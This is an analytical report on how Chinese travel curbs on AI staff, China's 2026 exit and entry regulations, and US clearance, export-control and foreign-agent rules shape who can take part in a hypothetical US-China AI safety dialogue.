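### How China tightened travel for AI staff

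China has long controlled the travel of people it considers important. State-owned companies hold their senior executives' passports, and the authorities restrict travel by nuclear scientists and prominent university researchers, according to Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*. Engineers at private AI companies had more freedom, though some had to report their trips to the authorities.

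In early 2025, officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province began warning AI entrepreneurs and researchers against visiting the United States. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* notes that this was advice, not an official ban. According to *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), the officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress. They also worried that the United States might detain executives and use them as bargaining chips, as they believed it had done with Huawei's Meng Wanzhou.

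People who did travel had to report their contacts in detail when they returned, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*. An engineer with that duty could not honestly promise a dialogue organiser to keep confidential who had said what. All three accounts rely on a single *Wall Street Journal* article with unnamed sources.

NDTV relayed a report that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns the AI developer DeepSeek, was holding the passports of key employees, especially those in research and development. The Decoder noted that nobody had confirmed whether the company or the government was behind the restrictions, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees they affected.

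Manus, an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore, agreed in 2025 to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion. In March 2026, China's economic planning agency summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Both men lived in Singapore, but that did not protect them once they returned to China for the meeting.

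By May 2026, government agencies had begun telling leading AI staff, including founders, researchers and executives, at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek that they needed approval before any trip abroad. Bloomberg reported that officials were choosing people by their importance to the country as well as by rank or employer. A junior engineer with rare knowledge might therefore need approval when his manager did not.

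In September the authorities extended the travel approval requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) says that officials plan to add more people over time, and that it is unclear whether the families of everyone already on the list must comply. An executive whose family stays behind has a strong reason to come home, and to avoid saying anything abroad that might annoy the officials who approve the family's travel.

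The reports from May and September also rely on unnamed sources, and the authorities have not published the list or the criteria for being put on it. The organiser of the hypothetical meeting therefore cannot check whether the engineer is on it. The engineer may find out only when an official tells him.

### The exit and entry regulations of July 2026

These approvals are separate from the exit and entry regulation published the same year. Premier Li Qiang signed the decree, which Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced on 31 July, and it took effect on 15 September. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the first seven articles in Chinese with an English translation.

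Article 4 gives three grounds for an exit ban on a Chinese citizen, each with its own decision-maker.

| Ground | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years from the end of the penalty |
| Unlawful or criminal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A central government department, or the government of the person's home province after an embassy or similar body has verified the facts | Six months to three years from the return to China |
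| A violation of export control, technology trade or other rules that may endanger industrial or technological security | The Commerce Ministry or another central department | None stated |

The second and third grounds matter most for a dialogue. The second covers conduct that is "unlawful or criminal", so the conduct need not be a crime. If the Tsinghua professor revealed a work secret in Singapore, officials could treat that as unlawful activity abroad and stop him from travelling for up to three years after his return.

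The third ground is a greater concern for the engineer. It requires only that a violation "may" endanger industrial or technological security, while the second requires that the conduct actually endanger national security and interests. The third ground also has no time limit. Since 2020, China's list of technologies that need export permission has included some AI techniques, such as personalised recommendations based on data analysis, so an unpublished technical explanation could count as a violation.

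CISTEC reads Article 4 as a clear legal basis for stopping anyone who might threaten national security, whether or not they have broken a specific rule. But Song and Guan (2026), lawyers who advise companies in China, say the third ground applies only to people who have committed a violation, and that officials may not stop someone merely because of his job or employer. The Chinese text supports their reading, although the phrase "other rules" leaves room for argument about which violations count.

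In practice the narrower reading gives the engineer little protection. As Song and Guan acknowledge, the Exit and Entry Administration Law already allowed exit bans. Article 12 of that law, in force since 2013, lets central departments stop any citizen from leaving who may endanger national security and interests, without requiring a violation. The 2026 regulations add detail to that power but do not replace it.

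The authority that imposes a ban must give the person written notice of the facts, reasons, legal basis and ways to challenge it. But it may withhold notice that could affect national security or a criminal investigation, and a ban connected with an AI dialogue could easily fall within that exception. HRIC (2026), a human rights group, objects that officials can punish conduct abroad without a court, a charge or a defence, and that people may not discover the ban until they have returned. The criticism is fair, though HRIC's summary omits the general duty to give written notice.

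Organisers could miss a smaller problem in Article 3, which requires travellers to give true reasons for their trips and lets officers ask for documents and electronic data to check them. Anyone who writes an invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy. If the British organiser calls the Singapore session a "technical workshop" to help get the trip approved, and officers find the draft statement to two governments on the engineer's laptop, they can refuse to let him leave. Describing the meeting accurately may make approval less likely, but the engineer could be blamed for a false description.

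A foreign guest at a session in Beijing could face similar trouble. Zhou (2026) notes in *China's new exit and entry regulation* that officials can ban a foreigner from entering for one to five years for making false statements in a visa application. They can also stop a foreigner from leaving. CISTEC points to an older provision that covers criminal suspects and others whom Chinese law forbids to leave.

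It is too early to tell how often officials will use the new grounds. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders would understand the power only "after there are cases of implementation". Dylan Loh, who teaches at another Singapore university, thought the rules were meant to "send a message" about leaks. If so, they could deter engineers from travelling even if officials never ban anyone.

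The regulations do not require AI engineers in general to seek approval before travelling. Song and Guan say that the regulations create no new approval system, and that an employer's refusal to return a passport is legally different from a ban that border officers enforce. So the approvals that Bloomberg describes seem to rest on instructions the government has not published. An engineer who ignored those instructions might get through the airport but could face consequences at work when he returned. Even if his employer approved the trip, another authority could still stop him at the border.

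Separate rules on foreign investment came into force on 1 July 2026. Where an export is prohibited, they restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad or giving technical guidance across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. A cautious company might apply the same test to an unpaid conversation in Singapore, even though it is not an investment.

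### American clearances, grants and jobs

Alexander Yen, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, considers it unthinkable that Western governments would restrict AI staff as China has done. In his view, a private-sector researcher in the West can ordinarily leave for a better job. He is broadly right about travel. American restrictions mostly depend on what people know, who pays them and whether they hold a clearance, and many people accept these conditions when they take a job.

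Under a directive in force since 2017, people with access to classified information must report private foreign travel, usually in advance, and some agencies also require approval. They must also report contact with anyone they suspect of working for a foreign intelligence service, and continuing relationships with foreigners that involve affection or personal obligation. Casual public contact does not have to be reported, but two days of drafting followed by months of emails might have to be.

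The former official in the invented meeting can therefore attend if she files the required reports. If she doesn't, she could lose her clearance and any consulting work that depends on it. If her old job gave her access to sensitive intelligence, she may also have to submit the joint statement for government review before publication. She and the Chinese engineer could both report the same dinner to their governments.

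Staff at the US Department of Energy's national laboratories need official approval to travel for work, and the department bars them from recruitment programmes sponsored by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Since April 2025, Congress has also barred most Chinese citizens from the non-public areas of the three nuclear weapons laboratories unless officials grant a waiver. These laboratories employ specialists in checking whether states keep arms agreements, who could tell the group which chip-monitoring schemes would be easy to cheat. The rules do not forbid them to attend a meeting in Singapore, but because they need approval, an organiser with six places may prefer a professor who can accept the same day.

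The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 denies federal research awards to people in "malign" foreign recruitment programmes, but it exempts international conferences and exchanges where scientific information is shared openly and reciprocally. The exemption does not apply if a foreign institution on a Defense Department list funds, organises or manages the event. A closed dialogue is also harder to describe as "open" than a scientific conference is.

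Some members of Congress want to go further. In 2025 the House attached the SAFE Research Act to its version of the annual defence bill. The act would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had worked with blacklisted foreign institutions in the previous five years. Congress left it out of the final law, but efforts to bar such ties continued in 2026. Such a retroactive proposal can affect scientists before it passes, because someone who accepts an invitation today can't know which ties will count against her next application. Universities that already refuse travel money from Chinese hosts are responding to the same uncertainty.

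Company employees need their employer's consent, and the employer can refuse without giving a reason. The evaluator's company could refuse because of export controls, because it wants to protect a product, or because its communications staff don't want her photographed with Chinese officials. She could resign and attend as a private citizen, but she would still owe her former employer confidentiality and would soon know less about its newest models.

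The Chinese scholar at the US university has to comply with both countries' laws. In Boston, US foreign-agent laws mean he has to consider whether anyone in Beijing has asked him to attend. What he says there could also count as unlawful conduct abroad under Article 4, and a three-year ban on leaving China would start when he next visited his parents there. For someone with a job and children in America, that could be worse than a fine. If he has a temporary visa, he may also need a new one to return to the United States from Singapore.

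### The six invited participants

The decisions in this table are judgements about what a careful person would probably do. They assume the meeting takes place in Singapore and Boston as planned and that the engineer's company is not on the Entity List.

| Participant | Rule that binds hardest | Permission needed | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| American evaluator | US export controls and her duty of confidentiality to her company | Her employer's, and a BIS licence for any controlled details | Attends with published material, or sends a policy colleague |
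| Former US official | Reporting duties that come with her clearance, and the Logan Act | Approval of the trip at some agencies, and possibly a review of the joint statement | Attends, and leaves private messages to Beijing to others |
| Chinese scholar in America | Chinese secrecy law, together with US foreign-agent laws | Possibly his university's, and a valid visa to return | Attends in Boston, may skip Singapore |
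| Tsinghua professor | Chinese secrecy law | Probably his university's, and a US visa for Boston | Attends with approved remarks |
| Chinese engineer | Travel approval and China's technology export rules | His employer's, and a government agency's if he is on the list | Declines, or asks to join by video |
| British organiser | Export controls on his notes, and FARA in Boston | None simply to attend | Attends |

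If the engineer stays in China, the group loses the person most likely to know how a Chinese company tests its models before release. He could say how much time the testers get, whether managers listen to them, and what happens when a model fails. The Tsinghua professor may know what the regulations require, but he has probably never had to delay a product launch.

Outsiders can learn some of this. DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies publish the weights of their models, so the evaluator could download one and test it herself. That would show how the finished model behaves, but not which dangerous abilities the developers found during training or which fixes they tried and abandoned.

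Without the evaluator, the American side would lose similar knowledge. If a policy colleague replaced her, the group could still agree that both countries should test for biological risks, but nobody present could say whether the proposed tests worked.

Discussion of chip monitoring would suffer even more without the two company employees. Of the six participants, the engineer has the most direct experience of running models in a Chinese data centre, and so of how an operator might hide some of its chips. The other four, a retired official, two professors and an organiser, would be recommending a technical system to two governments based largely on published papers.

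### What published participant lists show

The published evidence only partly supports the idea that the law favors retired officials, academics and well-funded institutions. The idea is plausible because retired officials without a clearance need fewer permissions, professors can discuss work they have already published, and a large think tank can afford a lawyer who knows FARA.

The most detailed delegate list is the one the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations published for the Beijing dialogue of October 2025. Many of the Chinese delegates held posts at universities or the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but the group also included Li Wei, a senior executive at a silicon wafer company, and the executive secretary of China's semiconductor industry association. So at least some people from a strategically important industry could take part, although they didn't have to leave China to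 do so.

The American list fits the claim less well, since five of the eight delegates came from business or a business association. Money and connections may explain their presence better than the law does, because a senior executive can spare a week in Beijing more easily than a junior engineer.

Neither side included anyone from a leading AI model developer, which is what we would expect if the claim is true. But the meeting covered the whole digital economy, from rare earths to 6G, so the organisers may not have invited anyone from those companies. It also took place seven months before Bloomberg reported the approval requirement, so it cannot show the requirement's effect. The delegate list includes only those who came, so it doesn't show whether engineers declined on legal advice or were never invited.

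All four speakers at the Sanders forum came from universities or research institutes, but a senator chose them for a public event, where academics are the usual guests.

Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, a Canadian developer, met Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023, according to the *Financial Times*. The Chinese participants reportedly came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. FARA, the Logan Act and the main export controls were all in force at the time, so American law did not prevent staff at leading developers from attending, at least when their employers supported it.

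For Chinese participants, having the government's trust probably matters more than being an academic. Bloomberg notes that Beijing restricted prominent university researchers long before it restricted private engineers, so a university post does not by itself make travel easier. A professor who advises a ministry may get permission quickly because officials know what he will say.

Organisers could test these explanations better than outsiders can, because they know whom they invited, who declined and often what reason the person gave. Comparing their records from before and after May 2026 would show whether engineers at Chinese companies had stopped accepting, but not always why, since some would give a polite excuse.

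### Joining by video

The engineer might be able to join by video, which requires neither a passport nor exit approval. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi spoke at the Sanders forum by video from China, and Brookings and Tsinghua held their dialogue online during the pandemic. Video suits a public talk well because the speaker plans to say only what anyone may hear.

A private technical discussion is more difficult. Chinese secrecy law applies to what an engineer says whether he is in his office or in Singapore. Song and Guan advise companies to ask whether remote access or spoken communication could count as sending controlled technology abroad. They do not answer the question, and a company lawyer who reads their advice may decide that a video call needs the same review as a trip.

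Video can also increase the American side's legal exposure. If the evaluator explains a controlled technique to the engineer over a link to Beijing, she exports it directly to China. BIS's exclusions for some conversations with foreigners elsewhere do not help her, because the technology has gone to China. If she joins from her home in Boston, she is working inside the United States, where FARA and Section 951 apply. Most of her work would have fallen outside those laws if she had traveled to Singapore instead.

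Either side can secretly record a call, and the engineer can't be sure who else is watching, since his manager might be sitting off camera. The evaluator also couldn't speak to him alone over coffee, which is often when people explain what they meant. In a mixed arrangement, the engineer could still usefully present his company's published tests by video and leave the call before the group drafts its statement.

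### Visas, money and pressure on organisers

Visa problems, which have little to do with the laws on secrets, exports or foreign agents, keep some guests away. A US visa can arrive after the meeting has ended. Since 2020 a presidential proclamation has also denied student and exchange visas to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to organisations that support China's military. It does not cover the short business visits that conference guests normally make, but extra security checks can delay those too. The delegates in Beijing asked the United States to avoid "unjustified visa denials". A refused US visa would keep the Tsinghua professor from attending a meeting in Boston, but not one in Singapore.

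Money also excludes people, though less visibly. A small non-profit might be able to pay for six flights but not also for legal advice in the United States, Britain and China. If it accepts a Chinese host's offer to cover costs, that raises the question of whether it must register under FARA. Large institutions can avoid this problem by paying for their own delegates, which explains their prominence better than any rule about who may attend.

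Companies also have commercial reasons to refuse. An AI developer may not want to lend its best evaluator for a week, or let a competitor learn what she is working on. Travel restrictions can reinforce that caution in China, where a company may worry that an engineer it sends abroad won't come back. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, doubts that restrictions are a good way to keep talent, because "carrots are more important than sticks" (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). Bloomberg suggests that ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers. If they do, organizers of future dialogues may find more Chinese AI experts living in the West and fewer who can describe what happens inside Chinese companies.

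Governments can also pressure an organiser without using these laws. Yang Fenggang, a sociologist of religion at Purdue University, was due to give a keynote at a Catholic conference on China in Houston in the summer of 2026. According to HRIC, Yang said the chair of the association's board told him in May that two Chinese officials had approached the chair on a trip to Shanghai and demanded that Yang be dropped from the programme. The organisers withdrew his invitation shortly before the event. The conference was not about AI, and the account is Yang's, but any American organiser who needs to keep visiting China could face the same demand about a guest.
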